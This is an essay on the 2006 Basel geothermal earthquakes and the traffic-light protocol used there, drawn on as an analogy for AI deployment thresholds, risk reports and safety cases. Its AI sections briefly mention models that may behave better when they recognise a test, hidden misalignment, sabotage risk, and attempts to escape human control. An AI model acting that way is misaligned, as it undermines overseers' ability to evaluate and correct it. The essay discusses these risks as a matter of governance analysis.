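# The Basel geothermal earthquakes and what they teach about halting AI deployments

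## The Basel project and how injected water causes earthquakes

In December 2006, a geothermal energy project began setting off small earthquakes beneath the Swiss city of Basel. Engineers were pumping water into granite almost five kilometres down to open cracks in the rock, so that they could later extract heat from it. They had agreed in advance on the tremor strengths at which they would slow and then stop the pumps. The largest earthquake, of local magnitude 3.4, came a few hours after they stopped pumping.

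Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make similar promises. Several have named a capability threshold, a level of ability in a model at which they will strengthen their safeguards or halt. Like the Basel engineers, they face the problem that some harms hardly show in a small trial and appear once the activity has grown. Basel is an unusually well-measured example, with one well, one operator and one cause.

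### A power station under a city

Conventional geothermal plants pump up hot water that already flows underground. The rock deep under Basel is hot but contains very little moving water. An enhanced geothermal system (EGS) supplies the water by forcing it into the hot rock, where it circulates before coming back up. *The physical mechanisms of induced earthquakes* (Moein, Langenbruch and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual target at three to five kilometres deep, in crystalline rock that lets almost no water through. Before a plant can run, its builders must open the rock by injecting water at high pressure, which engineers call stimulation.

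The plan was to make about a cubic kilometre of rock permeable, according to *Induzierte Erdbeben im Nachgang des eingestellten Geothermieprojekts in Basel* (Wiemer, Tormann and colleagues, 2017), the Swiss Seismological Service's later review of the project for the cantonal government of Basel-Stadt. One well would send water down into the rock, where it would warm to between 160 and 200 °C, and two wells would bring it back up. The plant would use the hot water to produce 6 megawatts of electricity and 17 megawatts of heat, enough to meet the electricity needs of some 10,000 households and the heating needs of 2,700.

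In 1997 the geologist Markus Häring published the idea of putting the project in a city. According to Wellstein, in *Erschütterungen mit Breitenwirkung*, Basel was chosen because the rock looked favourable, the city was willing and able to pay, and it already had a large district-heating network. Hot water loses its value quickly if it has to travel, so a site near the customers made economic sense. The city's utility, Industrielle Werke Basel (IWB), owned the site, a works yard in the Kleinhüningen district. Lee (2013), in *Case Study of Microseismic Management Systems for Basel EGS Project*, notes that the nearest flats were 80 metres away and that fuel tanks for a power plant stood next to the drilling rig.

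Geopower Basel, founded in 2004, owned the project. Lee lists eleven backers who together put up 67.89 million Swiss francs. IWB gave the most, 20 million. The others included electricity and gas companies from as far away as Zurich, Geneva and Ticino, and the energy offices of two cantons. Geothermal Explorers, Häring's firm, ran the technical work and put in 0.8 million, a little over 1 per cent. Häring later said that eleven partners had been too many to run a project efficiently and that three to five would have been about right. Basel-Stadt's role matters more for what came later. The canton supervised the work, but it had also given a non-repayable grant of 8 million francs, and its parliament had approved the investment.

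The preparations took a decade. A first exploratory hole failed at about 1,500 metres in 1999. A second, in 2001, went below 2,700 metres, and the temperature rose fast enough with depth to suggest 200 °C at five kilometres. The first full well, Basel 1, reached 5,009 metres in 2006. *Deep Heat Mining Project Basel*, a set of slides from the operator (Ladner, Schanz and Häring, 2007), reports granite from about 2,500 metres down and a reservoir temperature of about 195 °C. Six seismometers in boreholes around the city monitored how the ground responded to the water.

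In 1356, an earthquake with an estimated magnitude of 6.5 destroyed most of Basel. The city marked the 650th anniversary with lectures and publications in the same year as the injection, so everyone involved must have known that earthquakes could happen there.

### How water makes a fault slip

Rock at depth is full of old fractures and faults. The weight of the rock above and the slow squeezing of the Earth's crust clamp the two sides of a fault together, but also push one side to slide past the other. The fault doesn't slip as long as friction, which depends on the clamping, can resist that push.

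The National Research Council's *Induced Seismicity Potential in Energy Technologies* (2013) gives the condition for slip, known as the Coulomb criterion. Writing p for the fluid pressure, a fault slips when

|τ| = μ(σ − p) + c

- τ is the shear stress, the force per unit area acting along the fault.
- σ is the normal stress, the force per unit area acting at right angles to the fault and clamping it shut.
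- p is the pore pressure, the pressure of the fluid in the fault's cracks and pores.
- μ is the coefficient of friction, usually between 0.6 and 0.8.
- c is the cohesion, meaning whatever strength the fault would have with no clamping at all. For a fault that already exists it is close to zero.

The quantity in brackets, σ − p, is the effective stress. Fluid in the fault pushes outwards on both faces and carries part of the load, so the faces press against each other less strongly.

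A hypothetical fault with σ at 100 megapascals (MPa), p at 50 MPa and μ at 0.7 has a frictional strength of 0.7 × (100 − 50), or 35 MPa, so it holds under a shear stress of 33 MPa. If injected water raises the pore pressure by 3 MPa, the strength drops to 0.7 × (100 − 53), or 32.9 MPa, and the fault slips even though the shear stress hasn't changed. At Basel, the pressure at the top of the well peaked at 296 bar (29.6 MPa), roughly ten times the rise in this example, though the pressure falls off with distance from the well.

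Most of the energy of an earthquake like this comes from strain that built up in the rock long before the injection, and the water triggers its release. Ellsworth (2013), in *Injection-Induced Earthquakes*, points out that shear stress is commonly near the limit of what the crust can bear, even in the quiet interiors of continents, so a small disturbance can be enough. Moein and colleagues cite investigations in which changes in shear stress of only 0.01 to 0.1 MPa triggered earthquakes. The upper figure is about atmospheric pressure at sea level.

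Injecting water does not always cause an earthquake. The disturbance has to push a fault towards failure and be large enough to make it fail, and some faults creep without shaking anything. But granite like Basel's offers less protection than porous rock. In porous rock, rising fluid pressure makes the rock swell against its surroundings, and the extra squeezing offsets part of the loss of clamping on the fault. The National Research Council calls fractured, impermeable rock the worst case by comparison, because fluid pressure rises in the fractures with almost no such compensation. Fractures also store little water and conduct it easily, so the pressure can travel kilometres from the well. Because this takes time, some earthquakes, called trailing earthquakes, happen after the pumps have stopped.

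### The tremors were the point

Engineers stimulating granite want faults to slip. Ladner and colleagues explain that water lowers the friction on a closed fracture, which lets the stress already in the rock slide the two faces a little. The rough faces no longer match when they come to rest, so their bumps hold the fracture open and water can flow through it. By their measurements, the injection at Basel permanently increased the fractures' ability to transmit water by a factor of about 400.

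Each small slip is also a small earthquake, and engineers used the seismometer signals to map where the water had gone. Bachmann, Wiemer and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical analysis of the induced Basel 2006 earthquake sequence*, count about 11,200 recorded events while some 11,500 cubic metres of water went down the well. Wiemer and colleagues describe such tiny earthquakes as the tool for creating a reservoir, which takes thousands of them, so a stimulation that caused none would have failed.

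The useful effect and the harm were therefore the same process at different sizes. In a magnitude 0 earthquake, the patch of fault that slips is about as big as a dinner plate. For the magnitude 3.4 event, Ladner and colleagues estimate a patch with a radius of about 100 metres. There is no physical threshold between the two at which a slip becomes harmful. The engineers could not avoid causing earthquakes altogether, so they had to choose a maximum size they would tolerate and hope to stay under it.

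Moein and colleagues consider it still hard to say how large an earthquake the Basel project could have caused. Several theories tie the largest possible earthquake to the volume of water injected, but a rupture that starts on a fault under natural strain can spread beyond the rock the water has reached. In 2017, stimulation at another EGS project, near Pohang in South Korea, triggered a magnitude 5.4 earthquake.

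### Magnitude, shaking and the Gutenberg–Richter law

Magnitude describes the size of an earthquake at its source, on one of several logarithmic scales. Local magnitude (ML) is calculated from the largest swing on a seismograph, corrected for distance. An increase of one unit means a swing ten times larger and roughly 32 times the energy. Moment magnitude (Mw) is calculated from the area of fault that slipped, multiplied by how far it slipped and by the stiffness of the rock. Basel's largest earthquake was ML 3.4 but Mw 3.1, so a rule to stop pumping at magnitude 3.2 would have required a stop if it used local magnitude, but not if it used moment magnitude.

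Peak ground velocity is the highest speed the ground reaches at a particular place during an earthquake, measured in millimetres per second. An earthquake has one magnitude, but its peak ground velocity varies from place to place. Peak ground velocity is more useful than magnitude for judging the effect on a building, but less useful for judging what is happening to the fault.

Small earthquakes are much commoner than large ones, and by a surprisingly regular proportion. This is the Gutenberg–Richter law, which the National Research Council writes as

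log₁₀ N = a − bM

where N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or larger in some region and period. The constant a sets the overall level of activity (10 to the power a is the number of earthquakes of magnitude 0 or more), and b sets how steeply the numbers fall. With b equal to 1, a common value, each step up of one unit in magnitude leaves a tenth as many earthquakes. A higher b means relatively fewer large ones.

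The law can be used to estimate the chance of a large earthquake from the number of small ones. Wiemer and colleagues put the number of earthquakes of magnitude −1 or more at Basel in December 2006 at about 20,000. Magnitude 3.4 is 4.4 units higher. If b is 1, the law gives 20,000 ÷ 10^4.4, or about 0.8 earthquakes of magnitude 3.4 or more, so about one would be expected. But b at Basel was about 1.58 during the injection, which gives about 0.002, or one in some 450 injections of this kind. After the operator closed the well, b fell to about 1.15, which gives about one in six. These estimates are crude, because they extend the law over a very wide range of magnitudes and no network detects all the smallest events. But they show how strongly the result depends on b, which the engineers could only estimate as they went along and which changed.

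### The traffic light and what happened

The safety rule at Basel was a traffic-light protocol, which sets out in advance how operators should respond to measured tremors. Bommer and co-workers had described the approach in 2006, after its use at a geothermal field in El Salvador. According to *Validating induced seismicity forecast models* (2016), the original had three hazard levels, based on the size of the earthquakes, the peak ground velocity and the public's reaction. Basel's engineers used four levels. At the lowest they pumped as planned, at the next they could keep pumping but not any faster, at the third they had to cut the pressure or stop, and at the highest they had to stop and let water flow back out of the well. Experts chose the thresholds between the levels largely by judgement.

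The main injection began on 2 December 2006. Early on 8 December, people in the city felt an earthquake of ML 2.6, and the operator reduced the flow and some hours later stopped it. The ML 3.4 earthquake came about five hours after the injection stopped. People felt it over a wide area, and it did minor damage. Wiemer and colleagues report that the claims were mostly for small cracks in plaster and came to about 6 million francs; Baisch and Martin (2010), in *Seismic Risk Analysis of the Basel Geothermal (EGS) Project*, put the insurance payout at about 7 million. Three more earthquakes of ML 3.0 or above occurred by February 2007. The project stayed suspended until the canton ended it in 2009, after a study of the risk of continuing.

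### Harm that appears with scale in AI

We found no published work comparing induced earthquakes with AI governance, so the comparison is our own and only its details support it. Geothermal projects and AI systems can both cause harm that appears only at scale, because it is too rare, too slow or too dependent on wide use to show up in tests beforehand. The Basel engineers ran a small trial injection in November 2006 without trouble. An AI developer can likewise test a model for months, find little wrong, and then discover problems once a hundred million people have used it.

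Some AI abilities resemble the Basel project more closely, because the same process produces the benefit and the harm. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who patch them and the people who use them to break in. A developer can't remove the second use without losing much of the first, so it has to decide how much of the second to tolerate. But when a model invents a drug dosage, the error isn't a larger version of anything useful. The developer would gladly eliminate such errors, whereas the Basel engineers couldn't eliminate the tremors without also losing the benefit of the injection.

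Scale brings out this kind of harm in three ways, and the simplest is multiplication. Suppose a model gives seriously dangerous advice once in ten million conversations. A developer who runs 100,000 test conversations has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no such case, but a billion public conversations will produce about a hundred. If n independent trials produce no failure, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. So 100,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a rate of 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 failures in a billion conversations. Even that assumes the tests resemble real use, and users will try things that no tester thought of.

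This part of the problem most resembles the Gutenberg–Richter law, since in both cases more events mean more chances of a rare one. Seismologists can count small earthquakes and use the law's slope, b, to roughly estimate the number of large ones, although the Basel data show that this is difficult. Researchers have also tried to extrapolate from small tests to rare AI failures, but they have no slope that holds across different kinds of failure, and ten thousand harmless mistakes may reveal very little about the rate of disastrous ones.

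Other harms arise only when many people or systems use a model at once. If one employer's screening software rejects a certain sort of CV for no good reason, the applicant can get a job elsewhere. But if every employer in the city uses the same model, the same mistake leaves the applicant with no job at all. Trading programs that all sell on the same signal would be another case. Even thorough testing of one copy of the model can't reveal this kind of harm, because it comes from the combined effect of many copies. Basel is a poor guide here because it had a single well. Oil regions where many companies inject wastewater into the same rock are a closer comparison.

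Larger models also have some abilities that smaller ones lack. Developers make models more capable partly by training them with more data and computing power, and an ability can go from useless to reliable between one model and the next. People disagree about how sudden these jumps are, and part of the suddenness can come from counting only finished tasks. If a task has 20 steps and every step has to be right, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time finishes the task about 1 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it finishes 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent. The completion rate jumps even though the skill at each step improves smoothly. If the task is breaking into a hospital's network, testing whether the earlier model can finish it gives little warning that the next one can.

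A larger earthquake becomes more likely as the reservoir grows. Ellsworth notes that a larger fault can host a larger earthquake, and that the further the pressure spreads through the rock, the more likely it is to reach a large fault.

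## Assessing the risk before starting

The canton of Basel-Stadt had to decide whether to allow the injection, although nobody could tell it how likely the injection was to cause a damaging earthquake. Geopower Basel needed a building permit, and Swiss law required an environmental impact assessment for the permit because the plant would draw more than 5 megawatts of heat from the ground. The canton's environment office described the process four days after the earthquake, in *Welche Rolle spielten und spielen die Behörden beim Projekt Deep Heat Mining?* (Amt für Umwelt und Energie Basel-Stadt, 2006).

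A preliminary report in July 2003 already mentioned induced earthquakes. When Geopower applied for the permit in August 2004, it submitted an impact report by a private consultancy, which was open to public inspection and included a chapter on earthquake risk. No cantonal authority was responsible for earthquakes, so the environment office brought in Peter Huggenberger, a geologist at the University of Basel. The office's assessment ran to 19 pages, one of which dealt with accidents and earthquake safety. The office recognised the stimulation as a risk, but judged it extremely unlikely that people would feel a tremor, let alone suffer damage.

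The canton granted the permit in January 2005. The permit required the operator to change the drilling or the injection if vibrations exceeded 0.4 millimetres per second by day or 0.3 by night, so that the work did not seriously disturb residents. The office's noise-protection staff could agree to five times the daytime limit for short periods, as they might for a building site. Before injecting, the operator also had to show Huggenberger how it would record and assess induced earthquakes. The canton therefore approved the injection before the monitoring had been worked out. The operator's monitoring plan is dated July 2006.

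People who objected to the permit cared mostly about noise, and the operator paid for soundproof windows. German authorities across the border asked for a closer study of earthquake safety, but only well after the canton had issued the permit. The environment office replied that the permit already required one.

### A maximum borrowed from Alsace

In January 2007 the cantonal government answered questions from two members of parliament in *Interpellation Nr. 101 Heinrich Ueberwasser betreffend "Deep Heat Mining"-Erdbeben im Raum Basel* (Regierungsrat des Kantons Basel-Stadt, 2007). It explained that the operator had based its expectations on Soultz-sous-Forêts, an EGS project in Alsace where the largest earthquake had been magnitude 2.9. Both sites lie in the upper Rhine rift valley, and the government called their geology about the same. Since there was no other plant in similar rock, the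 operator assumed that Basel would behave like Soultz.

The Regierungsrat's main defence was that nobody could have quantified the risk beforehand, because the necessary data came from the injection itself. It said that a qualitative assessment was possible, and that the permit authorities and the experts had found it sufficient. It was less consistent about what those experts had expected. It told parliament that the experience at Soultz had not ruled out earthquakes above magnitude 3. It also said that neither the operator nor the experts had reckoned with a real earthquake risk, only with noticeable tremors, and that nobody had expected people to feel one so strongly. It pointed out that the Swiss Seismological Service's own scale described magnitudes from 3 to 3.9 as something few people notice, like a passing lorry.

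Huggenberger had told the canton something different less than three weeks earlier. In *Stellungnahme zum Bericht der Geopower Basel AG* (Huggenberger, 2007), he wrote that he and the Seismological Service had considered before the injection whether a magnitude 3.4 earthquake could happen, and had clearly answered yes, citing minutes from December 2005. They based this on the region's earthquake statistics and the volume of rock the operator meant to stimulate. He added that experts had repeatedly brought up noticeable earthquakes since the planning began, and complained of a tendency to play them down.

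Both accounts may be partly true. People can say that an earthquake could happen without expecting one, and neither statement gives a probability. But the minutes date from a year before the injection, when the canton could still have asked for more work.

The two sides also disagree about how early the Seismological Service was involved. The government listed it among the bodies involved from the start of planning. In Swissinfo's *Geothermal power is earth-shattering*, the Service complains that nobody consulted it over the initial authorisation, and its seismologist Nicolas Deichmann says it would have asked for clarification on further points. Huggenberger says that even the contract to monitor the injection went to the Service only because he and his colleagues insisted.

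### What anyone could have estimated in 2006

Domenico Giardini, the director of the Seismological Service, criticised the project in *Nature* in December 2009. Trabish (2009) reprinted extracts in *GEOTHERMAL AND EARTHQUAKES*. Giardini called Basel a textbook example of failing to come to terms with the possibility of causing earthquakes under a city. He blamed everyone involved, including the public, but acknowledged that the operator had a valid permit and had met all its conditions. He said in Live Science's *Earthquake Concerns Shake Geothermal Energy Projects* that the Service had never seen what it would call an adequate risk analysis, and that no expert had assessed how the induced earthquakes might connect with the natural ones under Basel.

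This involves some hindsight. Giardini conceded in Popular Science's *Does Geothermal Power Cause Earthquakes?* (2010) that the rudimentary analysis had seemed sufficient to most experts at the time. His own Service had also been the operator's monitoring contractor. Still, one can check the government's defence by asking what someone could have worked out from the information available in 2006.

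The Soultz figure alone would have given a rough probability. If an injection like the one at Soultz causes, on average, one earthquake of magnitude 2.9 or more, and b is 1, the Gutenberg–Richter law gives an average of 10^(−0.5), or about 0.32, earthquakes of magnitude 3.4 or more. The chance of at least one is then 1 − e^(−0.32), or about 27 per cent. Engineers had stimulated the rock at Soultz several times, so the rate for each injection was probably lower. With one earthquake of magnitude 2.9 or more in every four injections, the chance falls to about 8 per cent, or to about 4 per cent if b is also raised to 1.5. These estimates are crude, but even the lowest is too high to call "extremely small".

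They also show what was wrong with using 2.9 as an expected maximum. Later earthquakes can exceed the largest one recorded so far at a site. If two sites are alike and each has one similar injection, the second has an even chance of producing the larger earthquake.

In 2003, engineers stimulating granite in Australia's Cooper Basin had caused an earthquake of magnitude 3.7, and Huggenberger's reading list includes a study of that project. It was an imperfect guide because the stresses in the Australian rock are different, but it showed that stimulating granite could cause an earthquake well above magnitude 2.9. The Regierungsrat also wrongly told parliament that the oil and mining industries, which change underground pressures all over the world, had never set off a damaging earthquake. In 1976, an earthquake caused by gold mining had brought down a block of flats in Welkom, South Africa.

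Engineers could have estimated how strongly an earthquake would shake the city with more confidence than they could have predicted the earthquake itself. They knew the depth of the well and that people lived directly above it. Researchers had been studying how the ground in different parts of Basel amplifies shaking, and Huggenberger cites a 2002 dissertation on this. A general scale that compares a magnitude 3 earthquake to a passing lorry was a poor substitute for that work.

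Nobody could have known how this particular rock would respond. The geological model of the region was based on eight boreholes, most of them no deeper than about 1.5 kilometres and the deepest 2.5, half the depth of the reservoir. Huggenberger saw few ways of locating faults at five kilometres. The injection didn't settle the question either, because the odds calculated from Basel's own small tremors vary so widely with b. One of the experts consulted afterwards thought an earthquake above magnitude 4.5 unlikely but would not rule it out. The canton needed a further study, finished in 2009, before it decided.

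The government was right that nobody could have produced a reliable figure, but it treated that as a reason to have no figure at all. On that point, Giardini's argument is stronger. A range of 4 to 27 per cent is very wide, but it would have given the canton reason to plan for damage and warn people about it.

### The canton's several roles

The canton was closely involved in the project it was judging. It paid the project's grant, legally owned the land, and owned IWB, the largest investor. The environment office that assessed the application belonged to the public works department. Barbara Schneider, who headed the department, also supervised IWB and led the geothermal project within the government. Both IWB and the department had representatives on Geopower's board. Schneider also signed the answer to parliament in which the Regierungsrat promised that economic interests could not influence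 the upcoming safety review.

There is little evidence that this conflict of interest caused the weak assessment. The French and German authorities had no money in the project, and they too wrote mainly about noise. Most experts accepted the analysis. The clearer problem was that the people who understood earthquakes could not refuse the permit. The cantonal geologist had reported directly to the government until the end of 1995, when the post moved to the university and its role became unclear. Huggenberger argued that, in an impact assessment, the same body should have had both the expertise and the authority to give instructions. After the earthquake, the canton chose its laboratory in the health department, which had no part in running IWB, to lead the review.

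Residents heard in advance that tremors were possible. In September 2006 IWB's magazine went to every letterbox in the canton, 125,000 copies in all. It carried a notice that light shaking was foreseeable and that the operator would immediately reduce or stop the water injection if people felt any. A press release just before the injection repeated that people might feel something. The operator also held information events in Kleinhüningen, though it and the canton saw no pressing need for material in languages other than German. The French prefecture had advised telling people about possible tremors before any stimulation. The environment office noted that the prefecture's letter arrived after the office had finished its assessment.

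None of this mentioned damage. The Regierungsrat argued that nobody could have warned of what the experts did not expect, but conceded that the warnings should have been clearer. Giardini wrote that the public "reacts with a vengeance" if it thinks someone has hidden a known problem (Swissinfo, *Geothermal sector faces heat of public scrutiny*). A criminal court acquitted Häring in December 2009 because he had not hidden the risks and had followed scientific advice (AFP, 2009).

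### Risk reports and safety cases for AI

The closest thing in AI to Basel's impact report is a risk report, in which a developer describes what harm its models might do and why it thinks the danger is acceptable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a pilot version in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It rates the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible".

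Such reports are based partly on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in nuclear power and rail have long had to write safety cases. The main claim rests on narrower claims, and each of those rests on evidence, so a critic can say exactly which step fails. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The 186-page report is far more thorough than the single page on accidents and earthquakes at Basel. But it still uses words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" for its main claims, so in that respect it is also a qualitative assessment.

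Three researchers at METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, thought on balance that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misalignment low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They trusted this more than the safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims.

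An argument from limited ability works even if nobody knows what the model is inclined to do. Similarly, a geothermal engineer who doesn't know where the faults are could argue that an injection is too small to disturb much rock. But every new model needs a fresh demonstration that it still can't do the dangerous thing, and evaluators are running out of tests hard enough to show this. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper limit on what the model could do. METR couldn't establish one, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks. By November, METR's staff were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

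By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The company kept its rating of "low" for the risk of AI automating AI research, but was less confident in it because the models did so well on its best task-based tests that the scores were no longer very informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

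Conflicts of role are at least as sharp here as they were at Basel. The developer writes the assessment, decides on the release, earns the money and controls much of what outsiders see. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR (2026) took no payment for the summary of a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed it off. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be a good reason, but the public still has to rely on METR's word, whereas anyone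 in Basel could read the impact report.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside auditors can do much yet. Seismologists in 2006 agreed on how to measure an earthquake, but Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She adds that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could show to be false.

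### What the law requires before release

Neither the European Union nor California requires developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test those models, including with deliberate attacks, and to assess and reduce society-wide risks. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice also agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time it goes on the market. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risk and what part outside evaluators played.

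Basel's approval requirement was formally much stronger than those for AI. The operator needed an official's consent before it could inject, while an AI developer mostly has to assess the risk and show its reasoning. Basel's permit also covered the trial itself. AI rules apply mainly at release, by which time a company's own staff may have been using the model for months and giving it access to the company's code and computers. SB 53 partly covers internal use by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in it. But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", a weaker supplement to its main safety policy, has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

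### Approving a trial when only the trial gives the data

The only way to find out how the granite under Basel would respond to water was to pump water into it. AI developers can run a finished model millions of times on isolated machines before anyone outside uses it, so they can learn some of the risks in advance. But unlike granite, a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that a model's abilities and inclinations change suddenly with scale.

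When direct tests fall short, AI developers argue from earlier cases, as Geopower did, though they have more cases to draw on. METR could not find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities, but it compared the model with a series of predecessors and judged the advance roughly on trend. A trend across many models is better evidence than one site's record, at least as long as new models follow the trend.

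The comparison is weaker for misalignment. Anthropic argues that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones, but this assumes that someone could have detected the problem in the earlier models. Seismometers would have recorded a magnitude 3.4 earthquake at Soultz, whereas a test that misses hidden misalignment in one model may miss it in all of them. The models are also not independent trials, since the same company trained them by similar methods. Even ten independent successes would be limited evidence, because a process that fails 26 per cent of the time still produces ten clean results in a row about one time in twenty.

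An earlier case can also resemble a new one without carrying the same risk. Geopower compared the rock at Soultz and Basel and found it similar. But Soultz is more rural and has no known history of large earthquakes, as Live Science noted. An earthquake of the same magnitude would therefore do less damage there, and there was less reason to fear a big natural fault nearby. Similarly, two AI models might do equally well in every test, yet the newer one could do far more harm because people have given it access to their email, their bank account or a company's servers.

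A partial remedy is to state in advance when the comparison stops being valid. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that its conclusions also held for future models, but only within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A similar statement at Basel might have applied the Soultz figures to the rock but not to a city with flats next to the rig.

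Operators can also reduce the risk by holding the first trial where a mistake would do little harm. Giardini thought Basel was probably one of the worst places to start, and wanted future projects kept away from cities with a history of destructive earthquakes. The driverless-taxi company Waymo took a similar approach. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) describes its first deployments, with safety drivers on board and within set boundaries in suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather sunny. These deployments gave Waymo real-world data that no simulator could provide.

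In the *Nature* extracts that Trabish reprinted, Giardini says EGS projects are both scientific pilots and commercial ventures. The release of a new AI model is usually both as well. A developer could restrict its first users to work in which errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, but it would lose revenue, just as Geopower would have lost its heat customers by drilling in the countryside.

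## Choosing what to measure

Basel's traffic light system relied on three signs: the local magnitude of each tremor, the peak ground velocity at the surface, and reports from the public. Instruments can record slips in the rock that are far too small for anyone to feel, but residents call after the shaking has already frightened them. Signs closer to the harm give stronger grounds for stopping the pumps but leave less time to act.

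### Six seismometers and a two-minute alert

Traffic, trains and machinery shake the surface of a city all day, so it helps to put seismometers down boreholes, as the operator did with all six of its own. During the main injection the network recorded about 12,000 tremors, according to the Regierungsrat des Kantons Basel-Stadt, and seismologists could locate 4,000 of them to within about 100 metres.

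*Historical Seismic Monitoring of EGS and Conventional Geothermal Fields* (Nakata, Majer and colleagues, 2026) describes how seismic networks at American geothermal sites detect and locate earthquakes. A computer compares recent shaking at each station with the average over a longer period and flags a jump in the ratio. A lorry can cause a jump at one station, so the computer keeps an event only if about four or five stations record a wave within about three seconds of each other. Pressure waves travel faster than shear waves, so the gap between their arrivals at a station grows with its distance from the earthquake. The distances from several stations then give the earthquake's location.

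The Swiss Seismological Service sent an automatic alert within one or two minutes of a tremor at Basel, and a checked version usually followed after 30 to 60 minutes. From magnitude 2.0, the alerts went to the operator and to Huggenberger, the geologist advising the canton. From 2.5 they also went to the national alarm centre, and from 3.0 to the media, the police, the border guards and the public prosecutor. These levels were separate from those for slowing and stopping the pumps. The Service worked under contract to the operator, but its alert list prevented the operator from keeping a large tremor secret.

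### What the readings had going for them

A ground velocity of one millimetre per second means the same in Basel as in Alsace, and two teams with different instruments should get nearly the same figure. Magnitude is less consistent, because the two scales can give different values for the same earthquake, but seismologists have published how to calculate each of them.

The seismologists also knew roughly how often earthquakes occurred in the area naturally. If the area has about four comparable natural earthquakes a year, the expected number between the start of the main injection and 16 January 2007 was about 0.5. The Service counted 15 above magnitude 2 and three above magnitude 3. Even if the natural rate were five times higher, the difference would be clear without a statistical test.

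The tremors also clustered within a kilometre or so of the well and began when pumping started. By the end of January, the Regierungsrat had accepted that the injection caused the shaking people felt. It added that an earthquake was less likely to be linked to the injection the later it came and the farther it was from the well, but that nobody could yet quantify this.

Operators can now measure the background rate more deliberately. Nakata and colleagues report that eight sensors at New York Canyon, a possible geothermal site in Nevada, recorded no local earthquakes between late 2011 and mid-2012. Sensors at Fallon, also in Nevada, recorded few between 2016 and 2020. Years of recording almost nothing are worth the money because, if tremors begin soon after an injection, the quiet years are the best evidence that the injection caused them.

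Public reports had few of these advantages. They have no unit, and their number depends on whether people are awake, live upstairs or have been told what a small earthquake feels like. After the ML 3.4 earthquake, so many people rang IWB that the utility posted a notice on its website at about seven in the evening, and a hotline for questions and damage reports opened over the weekend. The calls did show how much the shaking bothered people, which no seismometer can record. But they were useless as an early warning, because the earthquake that prompted them was the largest of the project.

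### Do small tremors warn of large ones?

The scheme assumes that small tremors help predict large ones. The Gutenberg–Richter law gives one reason to think so, although its forecasts depend heavily on b, as the Basel numbers showed. Ellsworth went further in Stanford University's *Small earthquakes at fracking sites may be early indicators of bigger tremors*. He says the small earthquakes caused by fracking, the high-pressure injection that releases oil and gas from shale, "may act like canaries in a coalmine".

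A 2026 study of 70,000 earthquakes partly supports this idea. *Tiny tremors can't always warn when fracking will trigger a bigger quake* (Gramling, 2026) reports that tiny tremors often, but not always, came before the larger earthquakes linked to fracking. Such tremors would give an operator a reason to halt the injection.

In the Montney, a gas-bearing formation in British Columbia, the largest earthquakes struck early in the injection, with no earlier tremor above magnitude 2, so Geoscience BC concludes that traffic-light protocols could not have prevented them. The early timing also contradicts the usual picture, in which pressure seeps outwards and reaches larger faults later. Tremors below magnitude 2 may still have come first. A network sensitive enough to detect them might have helped, but only if someone had written a rule for how to respond.

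The Weiyuan shale gas field in China is a more confusing case. An earthquake of ML 5.6 struck there in September 2019, three months after the fracking had ended. *The 11-month precursory fault activation of the 2019 ML 5.6 earthquake* (Zi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that instruments close to the fault detected activity on it for 11 months beforehand, which is a very long warning. Yet *From Quiescence to Chaos* reports that the same fault zone stayed largely quiet from 2015 to early 2018, while companies fracked extensively around it. An engineer who reviewed the field at the start of 2018 would have had three years of evidence that the fault was harmless.

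The locations of small tremors can also reveal faults. In Oklahoma and Kansas, 60 faults produced earthquakes above magnitude 4 over about a decade. Almost all the region's notable earthquakes came from faults that nobody had mapped, but PreventionWeb reports that researchers could have traced 48 of the 60 from tiny earlier earthquakes. A fault's length limits how large an earthquake it can produce, so a map of faults helps estimate the worst case, which a simple count of tremors does not. But the researchers knew which faults to look for. An operator would have to pick them out from all the faults that produce only tiny earthquakes.

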